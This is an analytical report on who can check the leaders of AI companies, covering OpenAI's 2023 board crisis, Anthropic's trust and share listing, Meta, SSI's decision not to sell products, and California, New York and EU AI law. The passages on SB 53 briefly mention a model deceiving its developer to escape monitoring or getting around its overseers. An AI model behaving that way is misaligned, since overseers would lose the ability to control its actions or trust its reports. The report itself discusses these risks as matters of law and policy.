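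Sutskever described the preparations for Altman's removal in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had considered it for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from one executive, Mira Murati, and he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

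The outside directors had little information of their own. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman, who had lost his post as chairman, resigned. By Monday morning the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

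Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed as a director and was joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

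Employees had several reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the board had told them almost nothing. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

He also testified that when executives warned the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. The reply was defensible, since the directors owed their duty to humanity, not to the company. But if OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would have continued the work at Microsoft, under Altman, with no nonprofit overseeing him.

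In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that individuals' ability to leave was a weak check on whoever ran an AGI company. The threat by more than 90% of the staff to leave together was a very strong check, but they used it to protect the chief executive.

### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would have given up control in return for shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, held talks with the company, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

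The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions for not objecting to the conversion. Under those conditions, the directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

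This gives the foundation strong formal powers. But the two boards had nearly the same members when the conversion took effect, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

The directors failed to change OpenAI's plans in 2023, but the attorneys general succeeded. They had legal authority over the charity's assets, and employees and investors could not pressure them by threatening to leave. But they took months, and they could intervene only because OpenAI had been a charity.

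### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to go much further and remove Altman, among other changes to OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back.

The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Sutskever, Altman, Brockman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* described a page from Brockman's private journal as the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. In November 2017 Brockman had written that the founders couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they were planning to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had cited the entry in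 January 2026 when she let the case go to trial. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, on the condition that he control it.

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the jury hadn't ruled on the merits. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises to run it as a charity, and news coverage to early December 2026 shows no appeal ruling that changes this.

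Musk's lawsuit produced a great deal of evidence about how OpenAI's founders had behaved, but it left all of them in place. Bringing it also took a very rich plaintiff. Musk had given the charity millions and ran a competitor, so he had a claim and a motive that most members of the public lack.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, and they designed a different check. The company is a public benefit corporation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's explanation of its structure, acknowledges that this legal form lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit but makes them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of shares, Class T, to a trust with five members who have no financial stake in the company. The shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.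 The proportion they elect grew in stages and is now four of seven.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so outsiders have no say in who joins. By October 2026, only one of the original five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee. The others were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was empty. The vacancy arose in August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic is less independent than one who could never take one, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient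 with the company.

The Trust can't directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, but Anthropic's own account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. If the trustees objected to one of these actions, they would have to act through their directors.

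A single vacancy can remove the Trust's majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's charter, found that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break most ties. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would have left him in his job anyway.

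The rules for changing the Trust are the least clear part. Anthropic describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. An earlier version of the charter specified the votes required. But loops found nothing in the September 2026 version that lets shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

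*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the failsafe as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. It also cites a passage from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the Trust. The company itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders are among those who can enforce the trust agreement. If the trustees neglected their duty to humanity, the company they are supposed to check could sue them, but most people couldn't.

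### What the share listing changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The Trust kept its power to elect most of the board, and that power has no expiry date. The biggest change was in who controls the company's other decisions.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a new class of stock, Class F, with a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors and investors with preferred shares elected the third.

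The founders' votes far exceed their stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that the 846.8 million shares in the company's charitable fund are about 5% of the total. Anthropic therefore has roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders together own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but even after that the Class F share would keep its 50.1% of the votes.

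The arrangement has limits. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. No single founder can control it, an important difference from a company with one dominant owner.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold that share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing protects the Trust from outside investors but not from leaders and staff acting together. OpenAI's popular chief executive and his staff had to threaten to walk out to defeat its board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's leaders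 and staff would then be able to win by voting.

Because the independent Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

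The listing made the company easier to challenge in one respect. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. In a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion was a stake of about $19 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Such a case would still be hard to win because the purpose is so vague. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

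### A founder with most of the votes

Meta, which develops its own AI models and once tried to buy SSI, has no comparable check on its founder. Its annual report for 2024 states that Mark Zuckerberg can control the outcome of every matter that shareholders vote on, including the election of directors. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. At the time he owned about 13.6% of the company, which gave him:

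(10 × 13.6) ÷ (10 × 13.6 + 86.4) ≈ 61% of the votes

Meta's board can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he can replace the directors at the next election. In 2019 about 68% of outside shareholders voted to replace him as chairman with somebody independent, according to the campaign group Open MIC, but he outvoted them.

Nobody has to guess who is in charge at Meta, because a listed company, unlike SSI, must publish its voting rules.

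| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since 2025 | Anthropic since its listing | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the leader? | The nonprofit's board | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | The board; the Trust elects four of its seven members | The board, but the leader can replace it |
| What do they know? | Mostly what executives told them | A foundation committee reviews safety work | The Trust gets notice of some major actions | Mostly what management reports |
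| Can they resist staff and investors? | They gave way within five days | Untested | Investors, yes; founders and staff together, perhaps not | Investors can't outvote the founder |
| Who outside can go to court? | State attorneys general | Attorneys general and large shareholders | Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares | Shareholders, for breach of duty |

### Two readings of November 2023

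One reading of the OpenAI crisis is that formal checks fail when they conflict with money and loyalty. No court overturned the board's decision, and WilmerHale later agreed that the directors had been entitled to make it. The directors lost because almost all the employees who made the company valuable were prepared to leave.

The other reading is that this board handled the dismissal so badly that its failure proves little about better boards. The board gave no examples of Altman's dishonesty, told Microsoft almost nothing in advance, and appointed a successor who soon sided with the staff. Sutskever himself said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. A board that had published solid evidence on the first day and had a committed successor ready might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

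Both accounts have some merit, but I would give more weight to money and loyalty. A good explanation from the directors might have changed some employees' minds, but it wouldn't have removed Microsoft's job offers or the threat to the share sale. A check is also fragile if it works only when part-time directors make no serious mistakes over one weekend. Still, this is a single case, and the attorneys general showed that people with legal power and nothing to lose can hold out against the same company.

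If money and loyalty usually win, whether SSI has a board that can dismiss Sutskever may matter less than it seems. SSI's $32 billion valuation works out to $640 million for each of its roughly 50 employees, compared with about $110 million at OpenAI in 2023. Much of that value presumably rests on investors' faith in Sutskever, so directors who dismissed him could destroy most of what they were protecting. It would also be much easier for 50 people to leave with him than it was for 700 to organise a walkout at OpenAI. A rival could hire them all, and they would take the company's ideas with them.

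If a better design could have saved OpenAI's board, the unpublished details of SSI's governance matter a great deal. To remove Sutskever, SSI's directors, whoever they are, would need independent knowledge of the research and a successor ready to take over. They would also have to justify the decision, which would be especially hard at SSI because explaining a danger in the laboratory could mean revealing closely guarded work. Otherwise they would have to ask everyone to trust them, and OpenAI's staff refused to trust their board in 2023. Sutskever knows this problem firsthand, because he voted to remove Altman and then signed the letter opposing the removal. Nobody outside SSI knows whether that experience led him to give its directors more protection or less.

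The balance could change once an AI system can do most of the research. SSI's directors could still have the system if Sutskever and his colleagues left, so a threat to resign would worry them less. But Sutskever would also depend less on his staff and investors. The outcome of a dispute might depend on who could log in to the system and give it orders, whatever the charter said.

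## Does staying out of the market also put a company beyond public accountability?

Staying out of the market puts an AI company beyond most public accountability. Outsiders have no product to judge, and most legal duties on AI developers depend on revenue or release. A few duties would still apply to SSI if it has trained a large enough model, and a government with emergency powers could probably use them on SSI either way. The big commercial laboratories can also escape some scrutiny by keeping their strongest systems in-house.

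### The case for staying out

Sutskever's argument for staying out of the market is that competition pushes companies into decisions they would rather avoid. He told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race", which "exposes you to difficult trade-offs which you need to make". He liked the idea of focusing on research and coming out "only when we are ready, and not before".

He gave no example, but suppose a safety team finds a fault in a new model a week before launch, and a proper repair would take three months. If a rival launches in the meantime, customers may switch and never come back. A manager who ships the model with a partial repair is making a normal business decision. A company with no customers could spend three months on the repair and lose much less.

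Sutskever had seen a similar dispute at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the work on controlling superintelligence with him there, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Leike then joined Anthropic, which also sells products, so he evidently didn't think a laboratory had to leave the market to be careful.

SSI has also escaped only part of the pressure to hurry, which comes from rivals as well as customers. Safe Superintelligence promised in 2024 to advance capabilities "as fast as possible". If SSI's leaders thought somebody else was about to finish first, they would face much the same choice as the manager with the faulty model. Investors can also apply commercial pressure. Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were pressing for a product, and thought Nvidia would probably recover its investment through SSI's purchases of chips. If so, Nvidia,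 SSI's largest known investor, gains when SSI grows, whether or not SSI is ready.

Patel's more basic objection was that he couldn't think of another engineering discipline in which people had made the finished product safer mainly by thinking about safety. Aeroplanes crash far less per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them. He added that nobody yet knows what people will do with a superintelligence, so gradual access would help society prepare.

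Patel's examples are good evidence about ordinary faults but weaker evidence about a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible. Engineers learned from air crashes only because they could keep building aeroplanes afterwards. Sutskever still partly agreed with Patel, calling the case for showing people powerful AI "valid too".

### What the public gets from a product

When a company sells an AI system, people outside it gain at least six things:

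- Researchers, officials and competitors can test the system for themselves.
- Users who dislike it can leave.
- Journalists can report how it behaves, with examples that readers can check.
- People it harms can sue for damages.
- The company usually publishes a report on the system's safety.
- Voters and legislators get time to react before a stronger system arrives.

When SSI gives up customers, it gives up the check that comes from their power to leave. That check was purely commercial and never democratic, because customers hold it in proportion to what they spend. A corporation with a $20 million annual contract has as much of this power as 83,000 people who each pay $20 a month. Someone who never uses the system has none, even if they lose their job to it.

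Lawsuits are different, because an injured person can sue without being a customer and a public court decides the case. But they come after the harm, and a court can only compensate people who are still able to sue. Safety reports provide a small amount of democratic control when a legislature requires them, but a company that publishes them to reassure its customers can stop whenever it likes.

Testing and journalism supply facts that customers, judges and voters need to make good decisions, though they don't give anyone the power to decide. Britain's AI Security Institute could find ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards only because OpenAI had a model to test and planned to release it.

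Time to react is the most clearly democratic of the six, and legislators need a lot of it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament voted for rules on such models about six months later, but companies didn't have to follow the final rules until August 2025, two years and eight months after the launch. California passed its main law on advanced AI in September 2025. If a company showed the public nothing until it had something close to superintelligence, legislators would only start work then, and they might have only as long as the gradual release lasted.

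SSI has so far given the public none of these things. Consumer protection doesn't require it to, because a company without a product can't overcharge, mislead or injure its users. But having no product isn't reason enough if a company can gain power over people before it sells them anything, as it might by using a very capable system internally.

### The law in December 2026

The three most relevant laws are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's similar RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act, which covers companies anywhere that sell AI in Europe. SB 53 matters most because SSI has an office in Palo Alto.

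The two American laws define a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations, the company is a frontier developer | Same | Above 10²⁵, the law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
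| Annual revenue | Above $500 million, the strictest duties apply | Same | No threshold |
| Release | Requires a public transparency report | Requires a public transparency report | Nearly all duties depend on it |
| Internal use | Large developers assess the risks and send summaries to the state; every frontier developer reports serious incidents | Duties on large developers, closely modelled on California's | Mostly outside the law |
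| Research | No general exemption, but lending a model to others for evaluation isn't a release | The 2025 version exempted university research, which wouldn't help a private company | Exempts research and development before release |
| A developer with no revenue and no released model | A few duties, if it is past the compute threshold | Very little | Almost nothing |

#### Has SSI crossed the compute threshold?

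Nobody outside SSI and its suppliers knows whether it has, but it could have afforded to. Assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly right for a good AI chip from 2023. The training run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That comes to about $140 million. SSI had raised $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, and newer chips make the same calculation cheaper. But Sutskever told Patel that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest amount of compute, so SSI may not have run anything that large.

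California legislators based SB 53's threshold on computing power because, with today's methods, the most capable models take the most compute to train. SSI is looking for a method that learns much more from less. If it succeeds, it could build an exceptionally capable system using fewer than 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations under the law. The count does include later training by the developer, so a model that kept learning might eventually exceed the threshold.

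#### The $500 million test

SB 53's most useful duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The companies must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

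SSI has no product and no known revenue, so it almost certainly falls outside this group. Money from investors isn't revenue. Even if interest on its cash counted, $8 billion at 4% would earn $320 million a year, which is below the threshold. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Nvidia's revenue would put SSI far above the threshold, but Nvidia probably owns too little of SSI to control it.

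The exemption would continue for a time after a release. If SSI launched a system in January 2027 and earned $5 billion from it that year, the company would not become a large developer until January 2028.

California's legislators set the revenue threshold to spare small companies behind the frontier, which was sensible because few startups can pay for a training run of this size. SSI is an exception, having raised about 16 times the threshold without selling anything. The legislature partly anticipated this problem, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" companies, which would include SSI by any ordinary standard.

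#### What would bind SSI in California

If SSI is a frontier developer, it has several duties whatever its revenue. It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This covers internal incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury.

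SSI would also have to publish a transparency report when it released a model. According to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), every frontier developer's report must include details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. These details mostly describe the model rather than make a case that it is safe. Only large developers have to add summaries of their risk assessments.

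Frontier developers are also prohibited from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule restrains SSI less than it restrains companies that talk a lot, because SSI has made hardly any statements that could be false.

A serious weakness of these duties is that SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and given companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue a less demanding transparency report. Even the original maximum would have been small relative to SSI's funding.

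Another gap in the law is that its definition of catastrophic risk hardly covers companies that deliberately misuse their own AI. The definition applies to deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, when a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a company's leaders ordered and supervised would normally fall outside it, as would a gradual, bloodless concentration of power.

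#### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection is the part of SB 53 most likely to matter at SSI. A frontier developer of any size may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. Punished employees can sue, and a court can make the company pay their legal fees. If they show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

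The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, which could be a handful of people at a company with about 50 staff. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, and employees in Tel Aviv would probably have to rely on Israeli law. The law protects reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, but doesn't create a right to tell a newspaper. SSI also doesn't have to provide the anonymous internal channel that large developers must, although few complaints would stay anonymous for long at a company that small.

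If someone saw colleagues preparing to misuse a system, the danger might not count as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would still protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a crime or other breach of the law. It wouldn't help with a plan that was dangerous but legal.

#### New York

New York came close to passing a law that would have covered SSI. The version that JD Supra describes defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. By the estimate above, a single run at the 10²⁶ threshold could have met both conditions, whether or not the company had customers.

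Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state then replaced its compute test with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The revenue threshold spares companies from following two different rules, but it also exempts a rich laboratory with no sales from the duties that matter most.

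SSI could be exempt from the rest of the law because it hasn't made a model available anywhere. The amended law applies to developers who make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law will have a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services, but Davis Polk, another law firm, describes enforcement powers against large developers only.

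#### Europe

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold and a compute threshold ten times lower, but its duties fall on "providers", and a company has to place a general-purpose model on the European market to be its provider. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also leaves out models that a company uses purely internally, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

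One provision might apply before a model reaches the market. A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which it may know before the training ends. If SSI were training a model it planned to sell in Europe, the Commission could argue that this duty had already started. SSI could answer that it has no such plan, and nobody outside the company could prove otherwise.

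Europeans would learn little directly even if SSI did notify the Commission. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California requires companies to publish their transparency reports, while the European law requires them to make similar disclosures to regulators.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress hasn't passed a law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and a president can challenge state laws in court but can't repeal them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

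In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats won back control of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though a federal standard is now possible.

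California's law doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If SSI did secret work for the Pentagon, the contract could exempt SSI from duties under the law, and the public might not learn about either the contract or the exemption.

Overriding the state laws would change little for SSI today, because they barely apply to it. A federal standard could do more than both state laws if Congress based it on compute or spending, but it would do nothing if Congress copied the revenue test.

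### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar leading AI companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the plaintiffs relied on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own warnings that the technology might destroy humanity. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

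SSI isn't a defendant in the nonprofits' lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI's company and its foundation, and two companies in the SpaceX group. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) and the plaintiffs' own announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), name the same five groups. The SpaceX unit called "SpaceXSI" is unrelated to SSI, despite the similar name.

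The omission seems odd at first. One of the five practices the plaintiffs describe as unlawful is developing AGI or superintelligence. SSI was founded to do this and has never claimed to do anything else.

Evidence probably explains part of it. The plaintiffs can point to what the defendants' products have done and to years of statements by their executives, but SSI has no product whose failures they could describe. They are also suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent its own resources in response, but that would be hard to show against a company that has released nothing. The attorney general and local prosecutors can sue under the same law without showing a loss, and they might be able to use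 it to enforce the SB 53 duties that carry no fine for smaller companies.

No court had ruled on the allegations by mid-November. Even if the plaintiffs won everything they asked for, the order would bind only the companies they sued, and SSI would be free to continue. Someone would have to bring a later case against SSI, though a victory in this one would make that easier.

### What else could reach SSI

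SSI still depends on investors and chip suppliers, who can slow it down or ask to see its work. But they act in their own interests and don't have to tell the public what they learn. Nvidia looked at the research before investing, which is the closest thing to an outside review reported so far. A pension saver who owns Nvidia shares has a tiny amount of formal influence over SSI, but still more than a citizen who owns none.

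Export rules are public laws that apply even to companies without customers. They matter to SSI because it has an office in Israel. The United States controls where the most advanced AI chips may go. In January 2025 it also issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, including Israel, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Rules of this kind can stop SSI from moving its technology abroad, but they don't restrict what it does with that technology in Palo Alto.

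Emergency powers reach furthest. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to demand reports from any company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and safety test results. The requirement applied whether or not a company had revenue or released its model, so SSI would have had to report its first training run of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, seven months after SSI was founded.

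That order is good evidence that the gap in today's law is a political choice, because officials had found a way to monitor companies like SSI and then gave it up. A later president could try something similar and would answer to voters for using it, but might keep the reports secret from them. The executive branch would learn about SSI from such reports, but they would do much less to make the company accountable to the public.

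### Commercial laboratories can hide their best models too

Selling a product reveals much less if the company keeps a far better one for internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and SB 53 does not require a company to release a model at all. A company could continue selling older systems while using its strongest one only for its own research.

Customers, journalists and outside researchers can examine only the models on sale, which may lag well behind the ones that matter most. This weakens the contrast with SSI. A large company that stopped releasing its strongest systems would be following part of SSI's plan, with the same secrecy but far more chips and continued income from older products.

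But outsiders still know more about these companies than about SSI. They can infer the minimum a company is able to build from the models it sells, and SSI sells none. The larger companies also employ far more people who might raise the alarm. Their revenue puts them in SB 53's strict category, which requires them to send California summaries of the risks they find in internal models, including models they never release.

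Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so citizens can't read them, but they give an official the chance to notice a problem and act. No one in government is entitled to even that much from SSI. The comparison suggests that revenue makes a company accountable more through the law than through the market, since customers can't punish a company for a model they have never seen. A legislature can require the company to report on that model.

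### When insulation is legitimate

Democracies sometimes deliberately insulate powerful people from short-term pressure, most famously central bankers. Before an election, a government may want lower interest rates to make voters feel richer. If people expect this, businesses raise prices and unions demand higher wages in advance, and the country gets higher inflation without lasting growth. Politicians can avoid this by letting unelected officials set interest rates.

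In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts that a legislature may hand a task to an independent body to keep a promise that politicians would be tempted to break, but only under certain conditions. The legislature has to set a clear goal that it can monitor, on a matter where the public's preferences are fairly settled. The independent body shouldn't make big choices about society's values or about who gets what. It has to explain its decisions openly, and elected politicians must be able to take the power back.

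The Bank of England fits this description fairly well. The government sets its inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of nine sets interest rates to meet it. The Bank publishes the committee's votes, and the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can temporarily give the Bank orders, subject to Parliament's approval. Parliament can also end the arrangement by passing an ordinary law.

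SSI meets one of Tucker's conditions reasonably well. A company that has promised to put safety first faces a real temptation to break that promise when a competitor gets ahead, and insulation is a recognised answer to that kind of problem.

It doesn't meet the others:

- No legislature gave SSI its independence. The founders announced it themselves, and the state that registered the company would have done the same for a bakery.
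- Its goal is a "safe superintelligence", which has no equivalent of the 2% target. The founders decide what the words mean and whether they have succeeded.
- A superintelligence would raise exactly the questions about values and distribution that Tucker wants elected politicians to keep.
- SSI publishes no votes, minutes or explanations.
- The public has no ordinary procedure for withdrawing its independence. Investors might be able to, on terms that nobody has published.

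A fair objection to holding SSI to this standard is that Tucker wrote about bodies that exercise state power, whereas SSI is a private company doing research. Novelists and chemists don't need Parliament's permission to work in private. Anthropic and OpenAI have no public mandate to build superintelligence either.

The objection holds while SSI's work mainly affects people who chose to take part in it. It gets weaker as the company approaches a system that could affect everyone, and SSI's silence means outsiders can't tell how close that is. Central banks also give some reason for caution about even the best accountability arrangements. After the 2008 financial crisis they bought enormous quantities of bonds, which raised the price of assets that richer people mostly own, and Tucker worried that they had become too powerful. This happened even though the Bank of England had a target, published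 its votes and answered to Parliament.

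## What would give a private group the right to decide for everyone?

Building a superintelligence would not in itself give a private group the right to decide for everyone. On most accounts of legitimacy, that right has to come from the people who would live with the decisions. The exception is the view that good results are enough to give a group that right, and the best case for rule by experts rests on this view.

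The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive from normative legitimacy. Rulers are legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe they have the right to rule, and in the normative sense only if they actually have it. The normative sense matters more here because a superintelligence might be so persuasive that its owners could use it to convince people they had the right to rule when they didn't.

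### Four accounts of legitimacy

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that free people come under a government only by consenting to it. SSI has the consent of its staff and investors. A company with customers also has their agreement to its terms, though agreeing to use a chatbot isn't agreeing to let its maker govern. Locke thought that people consent tacitly when they live in a country and use its roads. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume's reply is even stronger for a superintelligence with worldwide effects, because nobody could escape them by emigrating.

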